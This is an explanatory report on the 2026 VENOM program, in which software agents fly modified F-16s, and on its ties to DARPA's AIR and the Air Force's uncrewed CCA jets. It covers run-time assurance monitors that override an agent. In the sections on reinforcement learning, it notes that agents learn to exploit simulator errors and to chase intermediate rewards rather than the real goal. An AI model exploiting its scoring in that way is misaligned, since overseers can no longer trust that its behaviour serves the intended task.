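# The July 2026 VENOM F-16 flights and the US Air Force's plans for autonomous combat aircraft

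## What was flown in July 2026 and which programs it belongs to

VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model) is a joint program of the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It has turned six F-16 fighters, which pilots call Vipers, into test aircraft that software can fly. Each still carries a pilot, but much of the interest in them concerns uncrewed aircraft. The Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fight alongside its crewed fighters, and these jets need software that can handle air combat. Officials present the F-16s as a place to develop that software, but it is much less clear whether CCA will use software developed this way.

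On July 16, 2026, DARPA and the Air Force announced that an AI agent had flown one of the F-16s. In this field, an AI agent is software, usually trained by machine learning, that reads an aircraft's state and sensors and chooses its next actions. The flights took place in two stages at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). In June the test team flew the modified jets to check that they still worked properly and safely with the new equipment. In July the team began flights in which an agent controlled the aircraft. The flights followed months of ground testing, as well as simulation work going back to 2024.

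A pilot sat in the cockpit throughout. Svan (2026), citing the two agencies in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, reported that the pilot handled the takeoff and was ready to take over at any time, and that the AI flew the aircraft for most of the flight. Neither release gives this division of labor. The phrase "AI-controlled F-16" in DARPA's headline therefore describes most of the flight, but not all of it.

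DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes earlier mock dogfights between a human-piloted F-16 and an AI-flown fighter, the X-62A, which is a one-of-a-kind research aircraft. In describing the July flights, DARPA (2026) stressed that the VENOM jets are standard F-16s from the operational fleet, and that engineers had automated their flight controls and sensors without changing the core software. An added kit lets the pilot hand control to the AI agent, and take it back, with a switch. The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) identifies the six VENOM jets as F-16Cs, the first three of which reached Eglin in April 2024 and the last in April 2025. The number of jets matters as much as the type, because testing how two AI-flown fighters work together requires more than the single X-62A.

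### The organizations and the people

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, pays companies and universities for work that may or may not end up in service. It does not run fighter squadrons or buy aircraft for them. The Air Force has its own research organization, the Air Force Research Laboratory, whose Autonomy Capability Team (ACT3) works with DARPA on VENOM.

Two wings based at Eglin share the testing. The 96th Test Wing does developmental testing, which checks whether new equipment works and is safe. The 53rd Wing does operational testing, which checks whether the equipment is useful to the people who would fight with it. The Air Force often does these one after the other, but at Eglin pilots from both wings fly from the same base. This lets them compare notes daily, according to a test lead quoted in Brewer and King's *F-16s arrive to be modified for autonomous testing*. So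 far the 96th has done most of the flying, through its 40th Flight Test Squadron. Stevens, a VENOM test pilot with that squadron, called the first flights a "starting line".

The announcement came during a change of program manager. Brigadier General James Valpiani, the DARPA program manager who spoke for the project in July, was due to leave at the end of that month. He had joined DARPA in July 2025 after serving as commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, according to the agency's staff biography, *James Valpiani*. His next post is dean of the faculty at the U.S. Air Force Academy, according to the academy's *Academy to welcome new Dean of the Faculty*, which adds that he has flown the X-62A. His successor, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, came to the agency in June 2026, and DARPA's *Patrick Highland* lists air combat autonomy and human-machine teaming first among his research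 interests. Terry Wilson of ACT3 stays on as deputy program manager.

Valpiani's comments in the July release were more guarded than its headline. He said "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI". Highland called the flights an "early glimpse" of what AI agents might do.

### How ACE, VENOM, AIR and CCA fit together

News coverage tends to conflate four programs, ACE, VENOM, AIR and CCA. ACE (Air Combat Evolution) is a DARPA research program that began in 2019 and used dogfighting as its test problem. Its stated purpose was to increase pilots' trust in combat software (DARPA, 2019). ACE flew its agents on the X-62A, and VENOM began under ACE to provide more test aircraft of a more ordinary kind. AIR (Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements) is the DARPA research program that now uses the VENOM aircraft to develop agents for long-range combat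 between groups of jets. DefenseScoop (2022) reported AIR's first call for proposals in November 2022, when DARPA already planned to start on F-16s. Under CCA, the Air Force is buying uncrewed jets from manufacturers to put into service.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *VENOM F-16s Getting Closer to First Flight* describes VENOM as separate from the X-62A effort. The aircraft are separate, but both efforts grew out of ACE.

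According to the same magazine, the Air Force wants CCA largely because of cost. Its number of combat aircraft is shrinking, and uncrewed jets cost less than crewed ones. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reported a demonstration of how CCA are meant to be used, in which the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave high-level directives to an FQ-44, a CCA built by Anduril. A person flying one jet cannot also steer another by remote control, so the uncrewed aircraft has to turn a broad instruction into flight by itself. It does this with mission autonomy, the software that carries out its combat tasks, which the Air Force buys separately from the airframe.

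### What an agent learns, and who watches it

An agent of this kind does most of its learning in simulation. The simulator computes each aircraft's position and motion, and the agent uses them to choose a control input. The simulator then computes the result, and the cycle repeats. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the agent gains points for good outcomes, such as getting behind the opponent, and loses points for bad ones, such as hitting the ground. The training procedure adjusts the software to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

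Simulated fights don't have to run at the speed of real flight, so an agent can get through far more of them than any human pilot could. King reports in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that the Eglin team began simulated fights for VENOM in 2024 with one aircraft against another and had moved on to two against two by the spring of 2025. Major Trent McMullen of the 40th Flight Test Squadron explained that the team could run one scenario 1,000 times, study how the agent's decisions varied and advise the developers on what to fix. The method goes back to the start of ACE. *AlphaDogfight Trials*, by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes how the laboratory built an arena of simulated dogfights for DARPA to test whether agents could learn basic fighter maneuvers at all.

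A simulator is only a model of an aircraft and the air around it. DARPA (2023) reported that when the ACE team moved its agents from the simulator to the X-62A, it ran into no major problems but saw some differences from the simulated results. Such differences are the basic reason to put agents into real jets with a pilot behind the controls.

Air combat within visual range poses different problems for an agent than combat beyond it. In a dogfight, the opponents can see each other, and much of the problem is geometry and energy, such as which aircraft can turn tighter, which has speed to spare, and which has its nose pointed at the other. Beyond visual range, the two sides search for each other with radar and other sensors and fire missiles before either can see the other. Each side has to act on partial information, some of which the enemy may have faked. Mock dogfights flown by AI have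 become routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and long-range combat is the next step. AIR is meant for that step, particularly for multi-ship combat, in which several aircraft act together.

DARPA describes the VENOM tests as human-*on*-the-loop, meaning that the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In a human-*in*-the-loop system, the machine acts only after a person approves the action. Lieutenant Colonel Joe Gagnon, who commanded the operational test squadron when the first jets arrived, told Brewer and King that the pilot can start and stop specific algorithms during the flight. He also promised that a VENOM aircraft would never "fly by itself" without a human component.

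That promise covers six test aircraft and how agents fly them. It does not cover CCA or who would approve a missile shot.

### What the two agencies left unsaid

DARPA and the Air Force both called the event a milestone but disclosed very little about the flying. Neither said how many sorties were flown or described any maneuvers, so an outsider cannot tell whether the agent held a steady course or fought a simulated enemy. The number of jets is also unclear. The laboratory refers to F-16s that began flying in June, while DARPA describes one aircraft in tests with an agent.

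Neither agency identified the agent's developer. AIR has several contractors, so any guess would be unreliable. BAE Systems' *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcement (AIR) program to advance autonomous air combat* (2024) announced a $4 million contract for the program's first phase, and Trimble's *EpiSci/PhysicsAI Named First Winner Of DARPA Air Autonomy Program* reported that another team had been selected. DARPA also expects to test multiple agents on the VENOM jets. The lack of information about the agent has already led to errors. The Debrief's *After Surviving a Dogfight in a Test Aircraft, DARPA’s VENOM AI-Controlled Pilot* treats the VENOM Autonomy Kit as the AI pilot and says the same software flew the X-62A in a dogfight only months earlier. The kit is the equipment through which an agent commands the jet. DARPA never claimed that the two aircraft had flown the same agent, and it had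 announced the X-62A dogfights more than two years earlier.

Neither release gives a date for operational use. The agencies instead described a plan to move from tests of single aircraft to tests of several flying together. Highland repeated this in August to the trade publication Shephard, calling it a "planned evolution" in *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*. Any date in an article about VENOM has probably come from a different program, most likely CCA.

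Neither agency discussed who would choose a target or authorize a weapon. In DARPA's release, "human-on-the-loop" describes a safety arrangement for experiments. DARPA's web page for the older ACE program outlines a division of work in which a person "may" select targets and weapons while the software handles maneuver and tactics. That page describes a research framework, not a rule for the VENOM jets or any later aircraft.

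### Two views of what the flights are for

From the start, officials have encouraged the view that the F-16s will supply the autonomy for uncrewed aircraft. Gagnon said in 2024 that the point of going fast with VENOM was "to ensure we get CCA flying as quickly as possible". DARPA plans in *AIR* to develop the software on crewed F-16s and then transfer it to an uncrewed combat aircraft. Its July release also names CCA among the programs that should eventually benefit.

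The other view is that the uncrewed aircraft are getting their autonomy in another way and will not need to wait for the F-16s. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that CCA running Shield AI's Hivemind had flown in a multi-ship formation and carried out beyond-visual-range tactics against other aircraft. AIR plans to use the VENOM jets for the same kind of combat.

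Both views could be partly right, but how far depends on three disputed points. The first is whether an agent developed on an F-16 with a person aboard would work in an uncrewed jet with a different airframe. The second is timing, because research that matures after the Air Force has chosen its CCA software can shape later batches but not the early ones. The third is who decides to use lethal force. A VENOM pilot who dislikes what the agent is doing can switch it off, but an uncrewed jet has no one aboard to do that.

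## How software takes control of the F-16, and what the tests have shown

The switch that lets a VENOM pilot take back control of the jet is part of the VENOM Autonomy Kit. According to DARPA, several contractors designed and integrated the kit under ACE. DARPA plans to test multiple agents on the same jets, so the kit has to work with software that doesn't exist yet.

### From the agent's command to the aircraft's response

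An ordinary F-16 already has a computer between the pilot and the control surfaces, the moving panels on the wings and tail that turn the aircraft. When the pilot pushes the stick, an electrical signal goes to this flight control computer, which works out how far each surface should move. Engineers call this fly-by-wire. It lets a software agent fly the aircraft by sending the computer the kind of request a pilot would make, without a mechanical arm to pull the stick.

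Neither agency has published the details of the VENOM interface, but *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly full account of how software commands the X-62A. In the flight tests it describes, the researchers' program issued two commands, a roll rate and a load factor, which is the number of g's the aircraft pulls. A Lockheed Martin module supplied the program with data on what the aircraft was doing and converted the load factor into a pitch rate. Lower layers of the control system then worked out how to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder, so the program did not need to contain anything about individual control surfaces.

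VENOM seems to divide the work similarly. The Aviationist reports that the flight control computer moves the control surfaces while an auto-throttle handles thrust. The auto-throttle is added hardware, because an F-16 pilot normally sets thrust with a hand lever. Without it, the agent could steer the jet, but the pilot would have to control its speed. Speed matters a great deal in a dogfight because hard turns use it up. In the X-62A tests, where the program did not control airspeed, Singletary and colleagues saw the aircraft lose speed rapidly on some runs.

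The kit also connects to the jet's mission systems, such as the radar, which are used for fighting rather than flying. An agent that could only steer would be of little use beyond visual range, where much of the work is finding the opponent. DARPA has not specified which sensors an agent can operate or how much control it has over them.

In flight, the agent repeats the same cycle as in the simulator, but the kit passes each command to a real aircraft, and the aircraft's response becomes the next input. The pilot starts or stops the cycle with the switch.

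### Why the core software stayed the same

DARPA stressed that all this left the F-16's "core software" unchanged, but did not define the term. It probably meant that the programs that stabilize the jet and run its standard equipment are the same as in other F-16s.

Leaving the original flight control code unchanged is safer. The F-16's designers made it unstable so that it would be more agile, and a pilot could not keep it in the air without the flight control computer. An error in that computer's code could destroy the aircraft in seconds. The original code has been used in flight for decades, and engineers would have to retest any altered version. Keeping the original also makes the switch more useful, because a pilot who takes over in a hurry gets a jet that handles in the familiar way.

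It should also make the conversion easier to repeat. If the agent sits outside the core software, developers can replace the agent without rewriting the code that keeps the jet flying, and technicians can fit the same kit to another F-16 with the same standard software. The X-62A can't offer this because it is a single, specially equipped airplane. AFRL, the Air Force Research Laboratory, says it has one system that makes it handle like a different airplane and another that lets outside software fly it. It is excellent for experiments because engineers can install a new control system in months instead of years and adjust it overnight between flights.

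It is unclear how easily the Air Force could convert more F-16s. DARPA describes the development as "scalable," and the design is sensible, but the fleet has only six jets. They still needed new hardware and instrumentation, and the first of them flew more than two years after reaching Eglin. Much of that time presumably went into design work and testing that later conversions could skip, so those could be faster. Neither agency has published the cost or duration of converting one aircraft.

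### Keeping the agent within limits

Unlike a human pilot, a trained agent usually can't explain why it chose a maneuver, and engineers can't confirm by reading through it that it will never command a fatal dive. One safeguard is run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted program monitors a complicated one and overrides it when necessary.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) sets out the basic design. A primary controller, either a person or an AI agent, performs the task. A monitor checks the aircraft's state and the primary controller's commands. If a command would violate a safety limit, a backup controller modifies or replaces it. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the backup, which are much simpler than an agent that has learned to fight. They don't have to repeat the safety verification each time the agent changes, which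 would save a lot of work on a test aircraft meant to carry many different agents.

For years, F-16s have used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, with human pilots as the primary controllers. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly nine g's. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

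A monitor has to look ahead, because an aircraft can be within every limit when it is already too late to avoid a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. The monitor should therefore check whether the backup could still bring the aircraft to safety if it took over at that moment.

Singletary and colleagues turned that question into a calculation and flew it on the X-62A in September 2024. Their backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. The program continually predicted what would happen if the aircraft began this turn immediately, and recorded the smallest safety margin, *h*, along the predicted path. It then mixed the pilot's command with the backup command:

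command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

When *h* is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. As *h* falls to zero, λ rises to one and the backup takes over completely. The constant β sets how early the program starts to interfere. The program handles g-forces more simply, by cutting off any request outside the range from 0.2 to 4 g.

A human pilot then spent five flights trying to break the rules, which included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a boundary around forbidden airspace. In one run the pilot kept trying to roll toward the boundary for about 25 seconds while the program held the aircraft parallel to it. The team counted all 14 test points as successes. However, the measured load factor overshot its limits by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's real response was more complicated than the team's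 model. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the program began to intervene rather far above the floor.

These small faults are directly relevant to AI. Hobbs and colleagues warn that any guarantee from a monitor holds only as far as its model matches the aircraft. A monitor that steps in early also limits performance, since it will keep an agent out of maneuvers it could have flown safely. And because these tests used a human pilot, they don't show how the filter would handle an agent, whose commands might change much faster.

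How much of this does VENOM have? The pilot's ability to start and stop the agent in real time is confirmed. So is the intention to limit commands automatically. Major McMullen told King in 2025 that engineers would check that autonomous commands "cannot break the aircraft or pilot", whatever the agent asked for. Those are separate limits. The student over Arizona blacked out in a turn that the F-16 itself survived, and a pilot who is only watching has less warning of a hard turn than one who chose it. (An uncrewed jet would have no such passenger to protect, so there are maneuvers that VENOM cannot safely try.)

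Nobody has said publicly how the VENOM limits work. A fixed cap on commands, like the one Singletary and colleagues used for g-forces, would stop a dangerously hard pull, but preventing a gentle descent into the ground takes a monitor that predicts the aircraft's path. McMullen's description fits either arrangement. The X-62A also has a "safety trip" that can automatically disengage its simulation system when the aircraft leaves a set range of conditions. AFRL describes that feature only for the X-62A, and neither July release mentions an equivalent in the VENOM kit.

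### The test sequence

The team added real equipment a little at a time, so that each stage could expose faults that the previous one would have missed.

The simulated fights that began in 2024, both within and beyond visual range, are meant to catch poor tactics and erratic decisions without risking a pilot or an aircraft. The 1,000 repetitions of a scenario that McMullen described help reveal rare failures. A mistake that occurs on average once in 500 runs has about an 86 percent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000. Repetition can't reveal an error in the simulator itself, though, because an error such as letting the jet turn slightly too tightly would be present in every run.

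The next stage was software-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers check that the agent's software connects to the aircraft's systems and exchanges data with them. An agent with excellent tactics can still fail here, for instance because a reading arrives late or in the wrong units. The stage after that was hardware-in-the-loop testing in an F-16 flight simulator, where McMullen's team planned to check the limits on aircraft and pilot. The simulator is the best place for this check because an agent can command a maneuver beyond those limits without anyone getting hurt.

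Ground tests on the modified jets took months. According to the Air Force's July release, they verified that the kit worked, that the test instruments and maintenance checks were in order, and that the aircraft was fit to fly. Ground tests can reveal faults that a simulator can't, such as a badly installed cable or an engine that responds poorly to the new auto-throttle. The test instruments had to work because engineers need good recordings to determine afterward why an agent did what it did.

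*Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) includes a photograph of the test pilot Stevens preparing for a flight on June 26. The team checked the aircraft in June, then flew them under agent control in July. Combining the two stages would have made it hard to tell whether a strange movement came from the kit or the agent. The flights under agent control are meant to reveal what the simulations got wrong about the real aircraft, as ACE's move to the X-62A had already done on a small scale.

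A person in the cockpit makes this last stage faster as well as safer. Matthew Niemiec, who led AFRL's autonomous aircraft experiments, said the X-62A could speed up the testing of autonomy tenfold, explaining, "Because we have a safety pilot, we can always turn it off." The X-62A seats two, but in the Air Force's account of a VENOM flight, a solo pilot must both monitor the agent and make sure the test meets its objectives.

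### Why two kinds of tester share the work

Developmental testers usually finish before operational testers begin. This order suits equipment that changes little once it works, but an agent may change after every round of training. If operational pilots found late in the program that an agent was safe but useless in a fight, the developers would have to retrain it and the safety testers would have to check it again.

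Safety and usefulness are also hard to separate in this kind of software. A cautious agent, or one with a very strict monitor, might pass every safety test because it never does anything that would win a fight. Developmental testers could reasonably approve it, but an operational pilot would see the problem at once and would also know which risks are worth taking. Because both groups are at Eglin, they can debate where to set a limit while the engineers can still change it easily. Lieutenant Colonel Jeremy Castor, who led VENOM's operational testing in 2025, said the arrangement reduces "stove piping", the habit of keeping knowledge within one group. Air & Space Forces Magazine expected it to speed up the ground tests too.

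Developmental testers have done more of the early flying, as one would expect while the main question is whether the aircraft works. The people who judge military usefulness have therefore had little flying to base their judgment on.

### What the flights showed

The July flights support two conclusions fairly well. A standard F-16 with the kit can fly safely, and its pilot can hand control to software. An agent can also control the jet in the air for most of a flight, since the agencies told Svan that one did. The second result was not new, because agents had already flown the X-62A, including in mock dogfights, but VENOM used a more ordinary aircraft, and more than one of them.

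The Air Force called the July tests successful but published no measure of success, so there is almost no public evidence of how well the agent flew. It would help to know how often the pilot took over and how often automatic limits changed or blocked a command, because a press release could describe a flight the same way with or without those corrections. An hour of flying without incident is decent evidence about the agent if no one had to correct it, but if a safety system corrected it forty times, the flight is mostly evidence about the safety system.

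Neither agency has published any results on combat performance. The two-against-two fights that King reported took place in simulation, and he gave no scores for them. Valpiani said that "hard questions" remain about combat AI, which seems a fair description of the evidence so far.

By early December 2026, neither DARPA nor the Air Force had released combat results from the VENOM jets. In August, Highland told Shephard about plans for multi-ship flying, but the tests under way were still baseline flights by single aircraft. In September, Aviation Week still described combat beyond visual range as the next step.

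On August 7, Ryan (2026) reported in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that the older X-62A had used data from an infrared sensor, which detects heat, to guide itself into position to intercept a T-38 training jet. This is closer to combat than anything the agencies have described for VENOM, because the software had to work from sensor data on a real aircraft. Nothing published so far shows a VENOM F-16 doing the same.

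## The case for the F-16s as the source of autonomy for uncrewed aircraft

The VENOM jets have no published combat results, so the case for them as the source of autonomy for uncrewed aircraft rests on what they make possible. Supporters mostly talk about speed. Gagnon said in 2024 that VENOM would help get CCA flying quickly. In DARPA's July release, Valpiani said automating a standard F-16 allowed "an efficient pipeline for developing dominant AI for aerial combat". Wilson looked forward to "moving these capabilities out of simulation and into the sky", and Highland saw an opportunity to create dominant autonomy for multi-ship combat beyond visual range.

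An air force needs a pipeline that keeps producing new combat agents, because enemies change their tactics and its own aircraft get new radars and missiles. With VENOM, developers can train an agent in simulation, fly it on an F-16, find out where the simulation was wrong, correct it and train again. The faster they repeat this cycle, the sooner they might have an agent good enough to fly an uncrewed jet.

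In its 2022 call for AIR proposals, posted by the federal contract data company HigherGov, DARPA described a development process and test assets as "equally important" to the combat AI itself. This strengthens the case for the F-16s. Even if the Air Force picks other software for CCA and VENOM's agents never fly in one, the simulators, flight data and test methods could still be useful to whoever writes that software.

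DARPA's research has influenced the Air Force's plans in this looser way before, by helping to show that uncrewed wingmen could work rather than by supplying their software. DefenseScoop noted in 2022 that Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, had cited ACE among the programs that helped prove the concept behind CCA.

### What AIR is trying to build

AIR covers offensive and defensive counterair, which mean attacking enemy aircraft and protecting one's own side from them. DARPA has divided the work into two technical areas, one for the models that make up a simulation and one for the agents that learn in it.

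The models have to be fast and accurate, represent uncertainty, and improve automatically with more data. Speed matters because agents need a lot of practice. If an agent needed a million five-minute fights, simulating them at the speed of real flight would take about nine and a half years of continuous simulation. A model that ran 1,000 times faster would finish in three and a half days. But detailed simulations of radars and missiles tend to be slow, and simplifying them usually makes them less accurate.

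One solution is to train a machine learning model to imitate the detailed simulation or the real equipment. BAE Systems (2024) described roughly this approach for its part of AIR. The company said it was using machine learning to model existing sensors, weapons and electronic warfare systems, which jam or mislead an enemy's radar and radio. It also planned to model the physics of aerial maneuvers this way.

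The models have to represent uncertainty because agents learn to exploit errors in them. If a simulator makes a missile slightly too effective at long range, reinforcement learning will tend to produce an agent that fires from too far away. A model that represents uncertainty gives a range of plausible performance instead of one figure. Developers can train the agent across the whole range so that it doesn't depend on the most favorable value.

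Flight data can narrow that range, which is the best technical reason to want the F-16s. Michael Planer, who leads the work at BAE Systems, said that reliable performance in air combat "requires a vast amount of data and rapid, robust testing cycles". Six jets can produce far less data than a simulator, but even a fairly small amount from real equipment could correct a faulty model.

In the second technical area, contractors develop agents that make tactical decisions in real time across several aircraft. DARPA calls this "distributed" execution, which presumably means that each aircraft makes its own decisions instead of waiting for orders from a central computer. That would be useful if an enemy jammed the radio links.

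DARPA's web page for AIR lists problems that earlier research "previously avoided": working with fully integrated sensors, scaling up to larger engagements, adapting to unplanned changes in conditions, and making predictions from uncertain knowledge of the enemy and of one's own side, including the effects of deception.

Some of these ambitions are older than AIR. In November 2020, DARPA planned to judge ACE's contractors on teamwork between aircraft and on how well they could move from visual range to a "more complex battlespace". Two years later, larger engagements were among the things researchers had avoided. That is a reason for some caution about AIR's plans, although AIR has several similar jets that can fly together, which ACE lacked.

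### Why long-range combat is harder for an agent

Dogfighting is in some ways an easier problem for machine learning than combat beyond visual range. The opponent is nearby, there is usually only one, and an agent that makes a bad turn loses its position within seconds, so it gets feedback quickly.

A simulator can give the agent an opponent's exact position, but a radar provides only an estimate and can lose the target altogether. A standard way for pilots to make a radar lose them is to turn at right angles to its beam. Many fighter radars filter out reflections from the ground by ignoring anything that approaches at the same speed as the terrain, and this can filter out the turning aircraft too. An agent that loses a target this way has to act without knowing where it went. The target may have turned back, dived or continued on a new course, and a good agent would prepare for all of these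 until it learned more.

AI flight tests are starting to use real sensors, as in the X-62A intercepts that Ryan reported in August. Those intercepts were against a single training jet, so they did not test how an agent would sort out several enemies that were trying to hide.

Consequences also arrive late. A missile that averages 2,000 miles an hour takes 72 seconds to cover 40 miles, and in that time a jet flying at 600 miles an hour covers 12. If the agent makes ten decisions a second, it makes 720 of them between firing and finding out whether the missile hit. Reinforcement learning has trouble with gaps like this. The usual method gives later rewards less weight, according to a number γ slightly below one:

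weight of a reward that comes *n* decisions later = γⁿ

With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives after one second, or ten decisions, keeps about 90 percent of its value. A reward that arrives after 720 decisions keeps less than a tenth of one percent, so it has little effect on training. Developers can raise γ or have the agent decide less often. They can also award points along the way, for example for reaching a good firing position, but the agent may then learn to seek those positions rather than to win. However they set the scoring, the result of a long fight follows hundreds of choices by both sides, many of which made no difference.

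Adding aircraft makes it harder to decide what each one should do. In a fight of four against four, there are 256 ways for each friendly aircraft to pick one target, and only 24 of them cover every enemy. The team must also decide when to fire and which aircraft should switch on its radar and reveal itself. Learning from a win becomes harder too. A jet that acted as bait may have won the fight for its team without firing a shot, and a scoring system that counted only hits would discourage it from doing so again.

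An enemy will also try to make these problems worse, using decoys and jamming that can create false targets or hide real ones. An agent trained against simulated opponents has learned to beat those opponents, and a real enemy has good reason to behave differently. Human pilots face the same problem, but they differ from one another. If every jet in a formation runs the same agent, a trick that fools one could fool them all.

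These difficulties also make each other worse. Suppose two jets hold different radar pictures and one of them fires at a decoy. The mistake may do no apparent harm until several minutes later, when a real enemy appears and the jet has no missiles left. By then the agent has made thousands of other decisions that could have caused the problem.

All this partly supports the case for the F-16s. If long-range tactics are the hard part of autonomy for uncrewed fighters, the Air Force needs somewhere to practice them with real equipment. The F-16s also suit the job because AIR, according to DARPA, combines its algorithms with feedback from human experts, and a fighter pilot in the cockpit is well placed to give that feedback while the agent flies.

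But flights by one jet at a time can't test whether four jets divide up their targets sensibly.

### The contractors and the money

DARPA planned to spend $70 million on AIR over four years. DefenseScoop reported that the call for proposals allotted $30 million to an 18-month first phase and $40 million to a 30-month second phase, with about six contracts at the start and options to continue up to four of them. Inside Defense gave the same sums but wrote that the F-16s would have a human *in* the loop. This was probably a slip, since DefenseScoop quoted "human on the loop" and the government uses that term in its description of an AIR contract.

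Four of the contractors or teams are publicly known. BAE Systems announced $4 million for the first phase, and Lockheed Martin (2024) announced $4.6 million for work on both simulation and agents. Systems & Technology Research (STR) of Woburn, Massachusetts, began work in February 2024 on a contract then worth about $5.9 million, according to HigherGov's record of the contract, *HR001124C0309*. Trimble reported that EpiSci and PhysicsAI won a place as a team to develop software for engagements with several aircraft on each side. The value of their award doesn't seem to be public. The three known amounts total about $14.5 million, roughly half of what DARPA set aside for the first phase.

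Several of these companies have worked on autonomous dogfighting since at least 2020. DARPA lists Lockheed Martin, PhysicsAI and EpiSci (then called EpiSys Science) among the eight teams in that year's AlphaDogfight Trials, and Lockheed Martin and PhysicsAI finished in the top four. DARPA is therefore asking some of the companies that trained agents to dogfight in simulation to work on the problems that those dogfights left out.

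The clearest sign that AIR has moved into its second phase is a further award to STR in August 2025. The award added $11.4 million to STR's contract, bringing it to $17.3 million, with work due to finish in February 2028, according to the Pentagon notice in ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. The notice refers only to "Option One", but the second phase was planned as an option, and the award came 18 months after STR started, when the first phase was due to end.

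Gizmodo thought that STR was the first company to reach the second phase. It may have been, but the notices don't reliably show which other companies are still in the program. According to the title of that page, they cover contracts of $7.5 million or more, so DARPA could have continued a smaller contract without one. STR's award is slightly more than the $10 million each company would get if $40 million were split evenly among four.

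DARPA moved the work on the budget line that used to pay for AIR to another line, Advanced Complex Systems. HigherGov's *Advanced Aerospace Systems*, a summary of the old line, therefore shows a request of zero for fiscal 2026, but DARPA did not cancel AIR.

### From the F-16 to an uncrewed aircraft

DARPA's plan to move the software from the F-16s to an uncrewed combat aircraft has not changed since 2022. It appears in the call for proposals, the official description of STR's contract, and AIR's current web page. Neither of the July releases mentions the transfer, but a short announcement about test flights could easily leave it out.

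DARPA has not publicly identified the uncrewed aircraft. It could be one of the CCA designs, a research drone or an aircraft that doesn't exist yet. DARPA also hasn't said how many aircraft it needs, who would supply them, or what an agent must achieve on the F-16 before it can move to the uncrewed aircraft. Gizmodo described the benchmarks for the uncrewed stage as undefined in its report on the STR award, and DARPA has not defined them in anything it has released since.

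This weakens the case for the F-16s, because the transfer is the step that would connect them directly to uncrewed aircraft. ACE's 2020 plan was more specific about the order of testing. DARPA intended to test the algorithms in simulation, then on small uncrewed aircraft, and then on a full-size jet in 2023. AIR has reversed the last two steps. There is a good reason for this, since small drones can't carry a fighter's radar and weapons, but it leaves the uncrewed flights until the end of the program, when there is the least time and money to fix unexpected problems.

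There may not be much time to move the software from the F-16s to an uncrewed aircraft. STR's contract ends in February 2028, about 19 months after the first agent flew a VENOM jet. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* (August 2026) placed the expansion to multi-aircraft flying in the next 12 to 24 months, which could use up most or all of that period. However, DARPA can extend contracts, and it could start work on the uncrewed aircraft while the F-16s are still flying.

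The software might also end up in piloted aircraft. According to HigherGov's budget summary, AIR aims to automate tactical tasks on them as well as to allow uncrewed aircraft to operate with minimal human oversight. An agent that managed the radar or suggested targets to an F-16 pilot would be a success for AIR even if it never flew an uncrewed aircraft.

### What DARPA has promised CCA

In July, DARPA said the tests on the VENOM jets will "pave the way" for pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft, and that the capabilities AIR advances will "ultimately" enable a range of future operations, including CCA programs. Shephard reported that the results should inform existing and future military AI programs, including CCA. None of these statements commits anyone to putting AIR's software in a CCA. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which is part of the service buying the aircraft, did not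 mention CCA in its own July release.

A military buying office that intends to adopt a research project can sign a transition agreement, which typically sets out what the technology must do, when the office will take it over and who will pay. No such agreement between AIR and the CCA program appears to be public, and neither does a CCA budget line for AIR's software. HigherGov's summary of the budget papers does name the Air Force as AIR's "transition partner", which means DARPA has a particular customer in mind. But the CCA office is only one part of the Air Force, and the label doesn't commit that office to anything.

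An agreement could exist without being public. DARPA wanted AIR contractors who could work on some of the most tightly restricted classified programs, and it might not publish an agreement that described what the software could do. Still, an agency with a firm buyer for its program usually has some reason to mention it, and DARPA had an obvious occasion to do so in July.

CCA's budget is also far larger than AIR's. *FY2027 Weapons*, from the Department of War (a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025), lists a request of about $2.58 billion for CCA in fiscal 2027, up from $900.5 million the year before. AIR's planned $70 million for four years would cover about ten days of CCA spending at that rate. Supporters of the F-16s can fairly reply that this makes AIR a bargain, because if it solves even part of the long-range problem, the Air Force could adopt the result for far less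 than it is spending on the aircraft. But CCA has enough money of its own that it does not have to wait for DARPA.

AIR's work could reach CCA without any agreement between the two programs, since a contractor could use what it learned on the F-16s in a product and sell that to the Air Force. Six companies already hold separate contracts for CCA autonomy software, as Smith reported in *GA-ASI, Anduril Win Air Force CCA Production Contracts* (2026), so anything from AIR will have to compete with their software or become part of it.

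## The case that uncrewed aircraft will get their autonomy by a separate route

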